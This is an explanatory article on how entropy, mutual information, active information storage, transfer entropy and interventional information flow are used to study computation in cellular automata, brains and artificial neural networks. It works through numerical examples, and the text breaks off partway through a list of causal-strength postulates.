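# Measuring the storage and transfer of information to understand what neural networks and brains compute

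## Entropy, mutual information and computing networks

Neuroscientists, physicists and machine-learning researchers use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to describe how networks compute. They record the activity of the parts of a brain, an artificial neural network or a simulated system, then calculate how many bits each part carries over from its own past (active information storage) and how many it receives from other parts (transfer entropy). Both quantities grew out of work on telegraph and telephone lines. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and measured the size of that choice in bits. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering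 problem". The mathematician Warren Weaver explained in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can therefore contain exactly the same amount of information.

People who study brains and trained networks usually care what the signals are for. Suppose a researcher has recorded the state of every part of a network at every moment. What can the researcher learn about what the network computes from the statistics of that recording alone?

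In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, and tracked all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games. The methods found some real structure, such as a component of the pooled activity that followed the chip's clock. But the results fell far short of the explanation an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes numbers to an arithmetic unit. One of the methods, Granger causality, is closely related to transfer entropy and tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another. It recovered some true connections and missed others.

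Artificial neural networks pose the same difficulty. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that researchers know every connection, every unit's activity and the whole training history of these networks, and can run almost any experiment on them, yet it remains an open question what they can say about a network's behaviour without simulating it in detail. Part of the difficulty is the phrase "what it computes", since one can view even a simple system with fixed rules as performing infinitely many computations, as Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) note in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, aim only to measure the operations that make up the computing, not to determine what a system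 is computing.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable before looking at it. If the variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

An outcome with probability p(x) has an information content of log₂(1/p(x)), which is larger for rarer outcomes, and entropy is the average information content. Each side of a fair coin has probability ½ and an information content of 1 bit, so the coin's entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has only 0.81 bits, because its result is easier to predict. Two independent fair coins together have 2 bits. Researchers can calculate a neuron's entropy the same way by dividing time into short bins and writing 1 for a bin with a spike (a brief electrical pulse) and 0 for a bin without one. A neuron that spikes at random in half of its bins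 has 1 bit of entropy per bin, and a neuron that never spikes has none.

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after the observer has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference that learning Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x|y) / p(x)].

*A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) illustrates mutual information with two linked coins. Each coin is fair by itself, but the two land the same way in 80% of throws. Two heads and two tails each have probability 0.4, and each of the mixed results has probability 0.1. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first coin before seeing the second and 0.72 bits afterwards, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

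Mutual information is zero only when two variables are fully independent, so it can detect a curved relation that a correlation coefficient misses altogether. It is also symmetric. Two coins give exactly the same amount of information about each other, so the number has no direction. It also does not show what form the relation takes. Two fair coins that land opposite ways in 80% of throws share 0.28 bits, the same as two that match in 80% of throws. Timme and Lapish note that we cannot tell from two neurons sharing 0.05 bits whether one excites or inhibits the other.

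Averages hide what happens on single occasions, and for these there is a local value,

i(x;y) = log₂ [p(x|y) / p(x)].

When the linked coins match, the local value is log₂ (0.8/0.5), or +0.68 bits. When they differ, it is log₂ (0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits. Weighted by how often they occur (0.8 and 0.2), the two values average to 0.28 bits. A negative value means that knowing one coin led the observer to expect the wrong result for the other. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2015), in *Bits from brains for biologically inspired computing*, call such an observation "misinformative". Local values are useful for studying networks because they give a number for each part at each moment, although the probabilities in the formula still have to come from the whole recording.

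### Conditioning and exclusive-or

Networks have more than two parts, and a third variable can change the relation between the other two. Conditional mutual information measures what Y adds about X for an observer who already has Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditioning on a third variable can lower the mutual information between two others. Timme and Lapish imagine three magic coins that always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit, but given the third coin they share nothing, because the third already determines both. Conditioning can also raise mutual information. Suppose two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads whenever at least one of them does. The first two share 0 bits, but given the third coin they share 0.19. An observer who sees heads on the third coin and tails on the first knows that the second shows heads, while the third coin alone would make heads only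 two-thirds likely. The local conditional value, log₂ [p(x|y,z) / p(x|z)], is log₂ (1 ÷ ⅔) here, or +0.58 bits. When all three coins show heads, it is −0.42.

The extreme case is exclusive-or (XOR), whose output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Wibral and colleagues build it out of neurons that respond to bars on a screen. One neuron responds to a bar in one place, and another to a bar in a second place. The experimenter shows four stimuli equally often: nothing, a short bar in the first place, a short bar in the second, and a long bar that covers both. The stimulus therefore has 2 bits of entropy. Each neuron responds to half of the stimuli, so it gives 1 bit about which one is shown. A third neuron receives signals from these two and fires when exactly one of them does, so it detects a single short bar.

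The third neuron fires half of the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. Suppose that an observer sees the first neuron fire. The output is then 1 if the second neuron stayed silent and 0 if it fired, and both are equally likely. The uncertainty is still 1 bit, exactly as before, and the same holds if the first neuron was silent. One input alone therefore gives 0 bits about the output. An observer who sees both inputs knows the output for certain, so together they give 1 bit. The chain rule of mutual information connects these figures:

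I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₂;Y) + I(X₁;Y|X₂), which here is 1 = 0 + 1.

For XOR, conditioning on the second input raises the first input's information about the output from zero to the maximum of one bit. The table compares XOR with two other relations, each with fair binary inputs, and its entries give information about the output in bits.

| Relation | First input alone | First input, given the second | Both inputs together |
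|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs and the output always equal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (output 1 when both inputs are 1) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| XOR (output 1 when exactly one input is 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The AND gate, a worked example in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), lies between the extremes. Its output is 1 in a quarter of cases, so it has the same 0.81 bits of entropy as the coin that favours heads three to one. Either input alone gives part of that information, and conditioning on the other input adds 0.19 bits. The gain is the same as with the three coins above because AND is the gate in that example with heads and tails exchanged.

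These figures depend on the statistics of the inputs as well as on the gate. If the first input to the same XOR gate stays fair but the second is 1 in 90% of cases, the output is the reverse of the first input 90% of the time. The first input alone then gives 0.53 bits about the output instead of 0. Wibral and colleagues similarly warn that the information a researcher finds in a neuron's responses depends heavily on which stimuli the researcher chose to present.

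### The systems that researchers measure

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update together by one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three binary cells form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255. Rule 22 sets a cell to 1 when exactly one of the three cells was 1, and it produces chaotic behaviour, as does rule 30. Rules 54 and 110 produce gliders, patterns that travel across the row and collide. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Lizier and colleagues use cellular automata as a testing ground because observers had long described their patterns in terms of computing, with blinkers (repeating patterns that stay in place) as memory and gliders as signals. They also examine a rule whose task is to settle to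 all 1s or all 0s, whichever value was in the majority at the start. Each cell's next value under this rule depends on its own value and those of three neighbours on each side, and the rule succeeds more than 70% of the time.

Recurrent networks are artificial neural networks whose connections form loops. A unit's next value depends on the network's previous state as well as on any new input, so researchers can look for information storage in the network's history. The Hopfield network, a classic example, stores patterns as stable states and settles into the nearest one when it starts from a damaged copy. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) splits the entropy of each neuron's output Y into the information it shares with the recurrent input R and the entropy that remains once R is known, H(Y) = I(Y;R) + H(Y|R).

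In a feed-forward network, signals pass once through a series of layers, from input to output, without loops. An ordinary trained network of this kind always produces the same activity for the same input, so all the entropy comes from the variety of inputs that the researcher supplies. "Past" and "future" need a definition, such as earlier and later layers or earlier and later steps of training. XOR also appears here as the standard example of input features that predict a target only in combination, and *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to introduce its measure of such cooperation.

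Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from other tokens, usually the preceding ones. It also contains a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the heads and the MLP add their results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Because the MLP treats each token separately, information can pass between tokens only through attention heads, which is the starting point of *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026). Researchers can compare statistics across layers and across positions in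 the text. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) does both and finds that entropy within a layer grows with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, after more tokens in deeper layers.

Neural recordings include the spikes of single neurons, the averaged voltage of a patch of tissue, and signals measured from outside the skull, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. To obtain probabilities, researchers sort the recorded values into bins and count how many fall in each. If a voltage lies below −1 millivolt in 1,298 of 10,000 time bins, Timme and Lapish assign that state a probability of 0.1298. *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* describes a typical study of the senses, in which the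 experimenter presents every stimulus many times because the response varies from one presentation to the next. A researcher can record every unit of an artificial network, but recordings from a mammal's brain leave out most of the neurons. If an output is the XOR of two inputs, an analyst who records only one of them will find no relation between that input and the output.

### Four positions

Researchers who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what the resulting numbers can explain. Lizier and colleagues hold that one can describe a system's computation by measuring how it stores, transfers and modifies information. *Stripping syntax from complexity* (Sloot, 2016) makes the same claim in stronger terms. Others insist that showing influence requires intervening on the system, because an unrecorded third variable can drive two parts of a network and make information seem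 to flow between them. Liardi and colleagues and *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) start from the view that a researcher must first split information into its kinds (unique to one source, redundant across several, or synergistic, as in XOR), a procedure called partial information decomposition. The most sceptical position is that amounts of information of any kind do not explain function, and the microprocessor experiment lends this some support.

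## Computation as storage, transfer and modification

A general-purpose computer has to store information, move it and combine it into something new. In *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann trace this division to Alan Turing by way of the computer scientist Christopher Langton. Lizier and colleagues built on it to develop information dynamics, a framework that measures each of the three operations in bits. The best evidence for the framework comes from cellular automata.

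### Langton's conjecture and Schreiber's objection

In 1990 Langton proposed that cellular automata behave in complex ways when their rules support all three operations. On his account, ordered rules mostly store information and chaotic rules mostly transmit it. Complex rules lie at a transition between order and chaos, with a moderate amount of both, because information that spreads too easily decays into noise. Langton also suggested which patterns do the work. Blinkers hold information, particles carry it, and collisions change it. (Particles are coherent moving patterns. They include gliders and also domain walls, the irregular moving boundaries between two stretches of background pattern.)

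Early attempts to measure transmission used mutual information, which is symmetric and so does not distinguish the sender from the receiver. Researchers usually addressed this by delaying one of the variables and calculating I(Yₙ; Xₙ₊₁), the information that Y's value at one moment gives about X's value at the next. In *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), the physicist Thomas Schreiber argued that this delayed measure still does not separate information that two systems exchange from information that they share because of a common history or input.

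For example, suppose Y is a binary sequence that keeps its last value 90% of the time and flips 10% of the time, and X copies Y exactly, one step late. No information passes from X to Y, but X's current value still gives 0.32 bits about Y's next value, because it equals Y's previous value and Y changes slowly. Schreiber's solution was to count only the information the source adds to a prediction from the target's own past. Y's latest value already predicts Y's next value as well as anything can, so X adds 0 bits.

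Schreiber tested transfer entropy on rings of 100 chaotic units in which each unit responds to itself and its left-hand neighbour, so influence can only travel to the right. In one ring, at a particular coupling strength, the units settled into a pattern that alternated in time and space. The delayed mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, although the units were neither producing nor exchanging new information. Transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber reduced the values in another ring to 0s and 1s. Weak coupling made each unit's next value slightly more likely to be the exclusive-or of its own value and its neighbour's. The neighbour's value alone gives no information about the exclusive-or, so the delayed mutual information was zero in both directions despite the coupling. Transfer entropy, which takes the target's own value into account, was positive to the right and zero to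 the left.

Schreiber also analysed the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping person with sleep apnoea. The delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of measurement resolutions. This fitted the patient's breathing, which came in bursts that seemed to begin when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber added that both signals could instead be responding to a common trigger. Transfer entropy excludes the influence of such a trigger only if the researcher has recorded it and conditions on it.

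### Measures of storage and transfer

Write X′ for the next value of a variable X and X⁽ᵏ⁾ for its last k values, where k is the embedding length. Excess entropy is the information that the past gives about the whole future:

E(X) = I(X⁽ᵏ⁾; X⁽ᵏ⁺⁾) as k → ∞,

where X⁽ᵏ⁺⁾ stands for the next k values. *JIDT* (2014), the paper on the software toolkit for these measures, distinguishes it from a quantity called statistical complexity, which is never smaller than excess entropy and covers all the information relevant to predicting the future.

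Active information storage (AIS) counts only the information in use at the very next step:

A(X) = I(X⁽ᵏ⁾; X′) = H(X′) − H(X′|X⁽ᵏ⁾) as k → ∞.

Its local value at one moment is

a = log₂ [p(x′|x⁽ᵏ⁾) / p(x′)].

The binary sequence that flips with probability 0.1 shows 0 and 1 equally often, so its next value has 1 bit of entropy. An observer who knows the current value is uncertain only about whether it will flip, which leaves H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. The sequence therefore stores 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Whenever it keeps its value, the local storage is log₂(0.9/0.5), or +0.85 bits. Whenever it flips, the local storage is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, which is negative because a prediction based on the past value would have been wrong. The average of the two, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.531 bits.

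Excess entropy is also 0.531 bits for this sequence, but it can differ from AIS. If a cell repeats 0, 0, 0, 1 forever, its past determines which of four equally likely positions in the cycle it has reached, so its past and future share 2 bits. The next value alone has only 0.81 bits of entropy, and the past predicts it completely, so AIS is 0.81 bits.

Active information storage (AIS) measures information stored in neural activity. Wibral and colleagues point out that it does not measure what a brain stores in its synapses, the connections between neurons. AIS is low for a neuron whose activity never changes, because there is no information to store, and for a neuron that fires at random, because its past activity does not predict what it does next. AIS is high only when activity is both varied and predictable.

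Transfer entropy (TE) is the information that a source Y gives about the target's next value beyond what the target's own past gives:

T(Y→X) = I(Y; X′|X⁽ᵏ⁾) = H(X′|X⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(X′|X⁽ᵏ⁾,Y).

Its local value is

t = log₂ [p(x′|x⁽ᵏ⁾,y) / p(x′|x⁽ᵏ⁾)].

Now let Y be a fair coin tossed at every step, and let X copy the latest toss with a 10% chance of error. X's past consists of noisy copies of old tosses, which are independent of the new one, so X stores 0 bits. Knowing the latest toss leaves only the uncertainty from the copying error, which is again 0.469 bits. The transfer entropy from Y to X is therefore 0.531 bits, the same amount that the flipping sequence stored.

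Lizier and colleagues call this form the apparent transfer entropy, since it ignores any other sources. Conditional transfer entropy also conditions on other sources, Z, which gives I(Y; X′|X⁽ᵏ⁾,Z). It becomes the complete transfer entropy when Z includes all the target's other causes. Conditioning on these causes can make the complete value lower or higher than the apparent one.

Wibral and colleagues use a vinyl record to distinguish transfer entropy from causal influence. A listener who plays an unfamiliar record receives information, because the ear's past activity does not predict what comes next. If the needle hits a crack and keeps repeating one passage, the groove still causes the ear's activity through the needle. But the ear's own past soon predicts all of its activity, so transfer entropy falls to zero. They consider zero the right value for a measure of communication, since the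 listener learns nothing new.

### How the next value splits into parts

Storage and transfer fit together in one sum. Suppose that X has two sources, Y₁ and Y₂, and that an observer learns about them one at a time. Before learning anything, the observer has uncertainty H(X′) about the next value. Learning X's past reduces it to H(X′|X⁽ᵏ⁾), and the reduction is the active information storage. Learning Y₁ reduces it further, by the transfer entropy from Y₁. Learning Y₂ then reduces it by the conditional transfer entropy from Y₂ given Y₁. Adding up the steps gives

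H(X′) = A(X) + T(Y₁→X) + T(Y₂→X|Y₁) + H(X′|X⁽ᵏ⁾,Y₁,Y₂).

Each additional source adds a term, conditioned on all the sources before it. The remainder, which Wibral and colleagues call innovation, is whatever neither the past nor any source can predict. It is zero in a cellular automaton if the sum includes every neighbour, because the rule has no random element. *Characterising information-theoretic storage and transfer in continuous time processes* (2018) groups storage and transfer as a system's "predictive capacity" and extends the analysis to processes without discrete time steps, such as neural spike trains.

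The table shows the sum for the two worked examples and for the late copy from the discussion of Schreiber, in which X exactly copies a slowly changing source. All values are in bits.

| How X gets its next value | Storage | Transfer | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its last value, with a 10% chance of flipping | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Copies a random source, with a 10% chance of error | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 |
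| Exactly copies a source that itself flips 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row X has no memory mechanism, yet it stores 0.531 bits, because its past reflects what the source was doing earlier, which predicts what the source will send next. Lizier and colleagues accept that a variable can appear to store information because of how something else drives it, while the physical memory lies elsewhere in the system. *On active information storage in input-driven systems* (2013) is about systems of this kind. High AIS in a brain area that receives a steady stream of input therefore does not by itself show where the memory is.

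The amount of information each source is credited with transferring depends partly on the order in which the observer learns about the sources, which the analyst chooses. Suppose X exactly copies a fair random source Y₁, and Y₂ matches Y₁ 90% of the time. If Y₁ comes first, it transfers 1 bit and Y₂ adds nothing. If Y₂ comes first, it transfers 0.531 bits and Y₁ only the other 0.469, although Y₂ has no influence on X. When X is the exclusive-or of two random inputs, whichever input comes first transfers 0 bits and the other transfers 1. Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013) note in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* that the total is the same in either order.

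Putting storage first is a choice of the same kind. In the last row of the table, an observer who learned about the source before X's past would attribute the whole bit to the source. Lizier and colleagues put storage first because anything predictable from the target's own past is not new information from elsewhere. With this order, information that the past and a source both supply always counts as storage, which affects every result below.

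### Cellular automata measured cell by cell

Lizier and colleagues ran each elementary cellular automaton rule on 10,000 cells from a random start and recorded 600 steps. They pooled all cells and steps to estimate the probabilities, since every cell follows the same rule, and usually used an embedding length of 16. They then calculated a local value of each measure for each cell at each step, which gave separate maps of storage and transfer.

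Storage was strongly positive in blinkers and in the regular background, where a cell's past predicts its next value. In rules 54 and 110 it was negative at travelling gliders. At one point on a glider in rule 54, the cell's last 16 values were typical of the background. After this history, the background continued 75% of the time and a glider arrived 25% of the time. The cell's value when the glider arrived had a probability of 0.52 overall but 0.25 after this history, so local storage was −1.09 bits. Four steps earlier, the same cell had the same history but the background continued, and local storage was +0.66 bits.

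Transfer entropy was high at the same points. The left-hand neighbour was already part of the right-moving glider, and an observer who knew its value could predict the cell's next value with certainty. Its apparent transfer was 2.02 bits. The right-hand neighbour was still in the background, which made the background look more likely to continue, so its apparent transfer was −0.90 bits. Storage and transfer also add up to the information content of the next value at this single point. Storage of −1.09 bits and transfer of 2.02 bits from the left total 0.93 bits, which matches the information content apart from rounding, and the right-hand neighbour then adds nothing. If the right-hand neighbour is counted first, the left-hand one has to supply about 2.9 bits to reach the same total.

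These results are the first numerical support for the long-held belief that particles are the main carriers of information in cellular automata. The measures used no prior information about gliders, yet transfer was concentrated in the direction each glider moved. But in Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, the background of rule 110 also transfers a little information, about 0.06 bits at one typical point, because a neighbour's value there indicates that no glider is coming.

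The result depends on including enough past steps. With one past step, neither transfer entropy nor delayed mutual information separated rule 110's gliders from its background any better than the raw picture. The gliders stood out once the analysis included six steps. The background of rule 110 repeats every seven steps, so an observer needs up to six past values to predict it. With fewer, the neighbours appear to send information that is already in the cell's own earlier states. With 16 steps, transfer shrank to the leading edges of the gliders. No finite number is strictly correct, since a glider that passed long ago can still affect what a cell is likely to do next.

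*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) measures transfer entropy between neighbouring cells in growing neural cellular automata, where the update rule is a trained neural network. It uses only one past step because the rule looks back only one step. But one past step was not enough to separate storage from transfer in elementary cellular automata, whose rules also look back only one step, so some of the measured transfer between trained cells may be storage.

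Rule 18 shows why both apparent and complete transfer are useful. It sets a cell to 1 if the cell was 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. In its background, every second value is 0, and each value in between is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each in-between value is the exclusive-or of the cell's two neighbours at the previous step. Apparent transfer from either neighbour is 0 at these points, while complete transfer is about 1 bit from each. Someone who calculated only apparent transfer would wrongly conclude that the background transfers no information.

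### Collisions and coherence

Modification is the hardest of the three operations to measure. Lizier and colleagues reasoned that when two particles collide, each source of information, taken separately, should mislead an observer about what happens next. They added a cell's storage to the apparent transfer from each neighbour and called the total the separable information:

s = a + t(left) + t(right).

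A negative total marks a point where the sources must be considered together.

In rule 54, two gliders moving in opposite directions can meet and leave a blinker behind. When they meet, storage is −1.09 bits and each neighbour transfers 2.02 bits, so the separable information is +2.95 bits. One step later, storage falls to −3.00 bits and the neighbours transfer only 0.91 and 0.90 bits, so the separable information is −1.19 bits. In rule 54 and elsewhere, the strongest negative values clustered shortly after collisions like this one, with a longer delay for the more complicated gliders of rule 110. Weaker negative values also appeared at every second point along gliders that were not colliding. Lizier and colleagues had not expected these weaker values, and explained them afterwards as computations that a glider continues when there is no collision.

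A more basic problem is that separable information adds two apparent transfers, whereas the sum that accounts for all of the next value adds an apparent transfer and then a conditional one. It therefore counts information twice when both neighbours supply it, and misses information that the neighbours supply only together. Lizier and colleagues now call separable information a heuristic, and the 2013 paper with Flecker and Williams proposes measuring modification as synergy instead. So the evidence that collisions modify information is weaker than the evidence that blinkers store it and gliders transfer it.

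The pictures also show differences that averages hide. Rule 22, which is chaotic, transfers an average of 0.19 bits per step from a cell's left-hand neighbour, compared with 0.07 bits for rule 110, which can carry out any computation. But rule 22's local values show no organised pattern of storage, transfer or modification. Lizier and colleagues concluded that complex rules are distinguished by coherence, meaning that the values at neighbouring points form lasting structures. This agrees with Langton's picture of chaos as transmission that destroys its own signals. Coherence is harder to state than the other quantities, because they judged it from the pictures and did not calculate it. When they plotted each point's storage against its transfer, rule 22 showed clusters like those of rules 54 and 110, and they eventually placed it between the chaotic rules and the complex ones.

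### A rule that takes a majority vote

Unlike the elementary rules, the majority rule has a task, so we can check whether a profile of its storage and transfer matches that task. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found the rule in the 1990s using simulated evolution. It makes the row settle to whichever value was more common at the start. No cell has access to enough of the row to count the values, so the cells have to determine the majority by passing signals.

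The row first settles into regions of all 1s and regions of all 0s, each of which records that its value was common nearby. In some places where two regions meet, a checkerboard pattern appears and spreads at one cell per step in both directions, signaling that the local majority is uncertain. In other places, a stationary blinker separates a region of 1s from a region of 0s and records that the two are evenly matched. When the edge of a checkerboard reaches a blinker, the tie breaks in favor of the region on the far side of the blinker, which advances over the checkerboard at three cells per step. When two of these fast fronts meet head-on, they create a new blinker, and the process repeats until one value fills the row.

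Lizier and colleagues measured this rule on 30,000 cells over 200 steps. Storage was high in the uniform regions and the blinkers. Transfer was high along the moving boundaries, including across three cells at a time for the fast fronts. Separable information was negative where the boundaries collided, by 1 to 2 bits in some collisions and by much more in others. The strongest single result for the framework is that the regions, boundaries and collisions played the same roles in this rule, whose purpose people understand, as in rules without a purpose.

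However, the knowledge that the rule takes a majority vote came from the evolutionary search, and terms such as "uncertain" and "evenly matched" came from a human reading of the patterns. Someone who had never heard of the task would see the same profiles. Lizier and colleagues accept this limit, and write that their approach is not meant to "determine what is being computed".

### Storing more than one bit in a binary cell

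Local excess entropy can exceed the 1 bit that a cell with two possible values can hold. In rule 54, it was between 5.01 and 5.32 bits in the blinkers and between 1.94 and 3.22 bits in the background. A local value above 5 bits means that the future that followed was more than 32 times as likely given the cell's past as it was overall.

Local values can exceed 1 bit for a binary cell even where the average cannot, but the average excess entropy can exceed 1 bit too. It is 2 bits for the cell that repeats 0, 0, 0, 1. A binary cell that depended only on its own last value could not produce this sequence, because a 0 is sometimes followed by another 0 and sometimes by a 1. The longest cycle it could sustain has two steps. In a cellular automaton, the cell's value also affects its neighbours, and some of that influence returns to the cell later. The neighbours' values in effect record the cell's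 position in the cycle. Lizier and colleagues compare this to stigmergy, in which animals communicate indirectly by leaving marks in their environment.

In an infinite row, a cell could store an unlimited amount of information this way. But cells share their neighbours' capacity, so adding up the storage of every cell would count the same memory many times. The right measure of a group's total memory is the excess entropy of the group as a whole. Peter Grassberger's estimates in the 1980s implied that this collective excess entropy is infinite for rule 22. Infinite collective excess entropy is not necessarily a sign of sophistication, because a rule that merely shifts every value one place to the right, starting from a random row, also has it. Under that rule, each cell's new value comes from further along the row, and an infinite row of random values stores an infinite amount of information.

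Storage measured at one unit of a network may depend on connections that run through many others. A neuron's active information storage (AIS) can reflect a loop that leaves the neuron and returns to it, even if the neuron has no direct effect on itself.

### The case for using the measures on brains

Wibral, Priesemann and Lizier brought the framework to neuroscience to fill a gap between what an animal does and what its neurons do. They start from the vision scientist David Marr's proposal to explain a brain at three levels: the task, the algorithm that solves it, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. Findings at one level do not determine what happens at the others. For example, a mechanical computer can win at noughts and crosses by searching every possible game, while a child can win with a few flexible rules.

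Researchers usually connect neurons to a task by presenting stimuli and calculating how much information the neurons' responses carry about them. This works best near the senses. Deeper in the brain, nobody knows which stimuli to choose, and the neurons receive only spikes from other neurons. Wibral and colleagues compare the researcher to a codebreaker who has recovered the original message but doesn't recognise it because it is in a language the team doesn't know. Measuring storage and transfer avoids this problem because it relates neural activity to other neural activity and requires no stimulus.

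They suggest using local storage and transfer to test predictive coding, which in one common version holds that neurons pass on mainly what they failed to predict. For each neuron and moment, a researcher could add up the local storage in the neuron's inputs, which shows how predictable the inputs were, and compare it with the local transfer from the neuron to its targets. If transfer is high when the inputs are surprising, the neuron is signalling prediction errors. If it is high when the inputs are predictable, the neuron is filtering for reliable information. The test needs simultaneous recordings from at least three connected neurons or areas, which are difficult to get in a brain and easy to get in an artificial network.

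Wibral and colleagues claim only that such an analysis yields a "footprint" of the algorithm in space and time, not the algorithm itself. Different algorithms for the same task should leave different footprints, so the measurements can rule some of them out. Lizier has sometimes claimed more. An abstract for a 2018 seminar, published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, states that the dynamics of storage, transfer and modification "directly reveal how distributed computation is implemented in a system". This is close to true for the majority rule, because Mitchell's group had already worked out the algorithm and the measures confirmed it. For a brain area whose task is unknown, many algorithms would be consistent with the footprint.

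## Influence established by intervention

Two different machines can produce the same recording. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a pair of binary units that alternate forever, with X running 0, 1, 0, 1 while Y runs 1, 0, 1, 0. In one machine, each unit copies the other's last value. In the other, each unit inverts its own last value, and the units are not connected. The transfer entropy between X and Y is 0 bits in both machines, because each unit's past already predicts its next value. Since the recordings are identical, no other statistic computed from them can distinguish the machines. An experimenter could distinguish them by changing Y's value and checking whether X's next value changes.

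Ay, Polani and others hold that showing influence requires intervention, so they regard transfer entropy as a measure of correlation. Its direction shows only which variable helps to predict which. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm but has no effect on it.

### Observing a value and imposing one

Ay and Polani start from the example of hydrologists, who track water by adding a dye that does not occur naturally in the river and looking for where it turns up. A researcher could similarly inject random noise at one point in a network and measure how much information the other parts then carry about it. However, the noise need not show where the network's other information goes, because information is not additive in the way that lets a little dye show where the rest of the water goes. Ay and Polani therefore calculate the flow in the undisturbed network from what would happen if someone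 set its variables to particular values.

Interventional measures use a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The probability that B has the value b when an observer sees that A has the value a is p(b|a). The probability of b when someone sets A to a is p(b|do(a)). Setting A cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Suppose A and B both copy the same fair coin. An observer who sees A = 1 knows that B = 1, but if an experimenter sets A to 1, the probability that B = 1 is still 1/2.

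The interventional information flow from A to B, while the experimenter also imposes the values of some other variables S, is

I(A→B|do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a|do(s)) p(b|do(a),do(s)) log₂ [p(b|do(a),do(s)) / Σₐ′ p(a′|do(s)) p(b|do(a′),do(s))].

The numerator inside the logarithm is the probability of b when the experimenter sets A to a particular value. The denominator is that probability averaged over the values A would usually take. If setting A makes no difference to B, the two are equal and the flow is 0. The formula resembles conditional mutual information but uses imposed values instead of observed ones. It gives the direct effect of A on B when S contains all the other direct causes of B, and the total effect through every route when S is empty.

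Suppose the experimenter holds X at 0 and sets Y to 0 or 1 equally often. In the machine whose units copy each other, X's next value is whatever Y was, so the flow from Y to X is 1 bit. In the machine whose units invert themselves, X's next value is 1 regardless of Y, so the flow is 0.

Fixing the value of a variable can also reveal a flow of information that observation misses. Let X and Y each copy a fair coin W, and let Z be the exclusive-or of X and Y. Z is always 0, so it gives no information about W, even to an observer who knows Y. If the experimenter holds Y at 0, Z equals W, and the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. Information flow differs from the flow of water in this respect, because blocking one branch of a river cannot increase the total amount of water that arrives.

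Researchers who cannot intervene can sometimes calculate the interventional probability from observations. Pearl's back-door adjustment does this with a set of recorded variables U that contains no effects of X and blocks every path between X and Y that enters X through one of its causes:

p(y|do(x)) = Σᵤ p(y|x,u) p(u).

For example, suppose that X and Y each copy a fair coin U with a 10% chance of error. Among trials with X = 1, Y = 1 with probability 0.82, and X and Y share 0.32 bits. Adjusting for U gives 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ = 0.5, the same as when X is unknown, so X has no effect on Y. The researcher must have recorded U, and all the relevant combinations of X and U must occur. If X copied U without error, X = 1 would never occur together with U = 0, so the recording could not be used to estimate p(y|x=1,u=0), which the formula requires.

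### Cutting a connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, approached the problem by first asking what any measure of causal strength should satisfy. They represent a system as a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, and propose five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without those arrows must still account for the statistical dependences in the data.
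- If X affects Y and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow is their mutual information.
- The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how often the different combinations of those causes occur.
- The strength of the arrow from X to Y is at least the mutual information of X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
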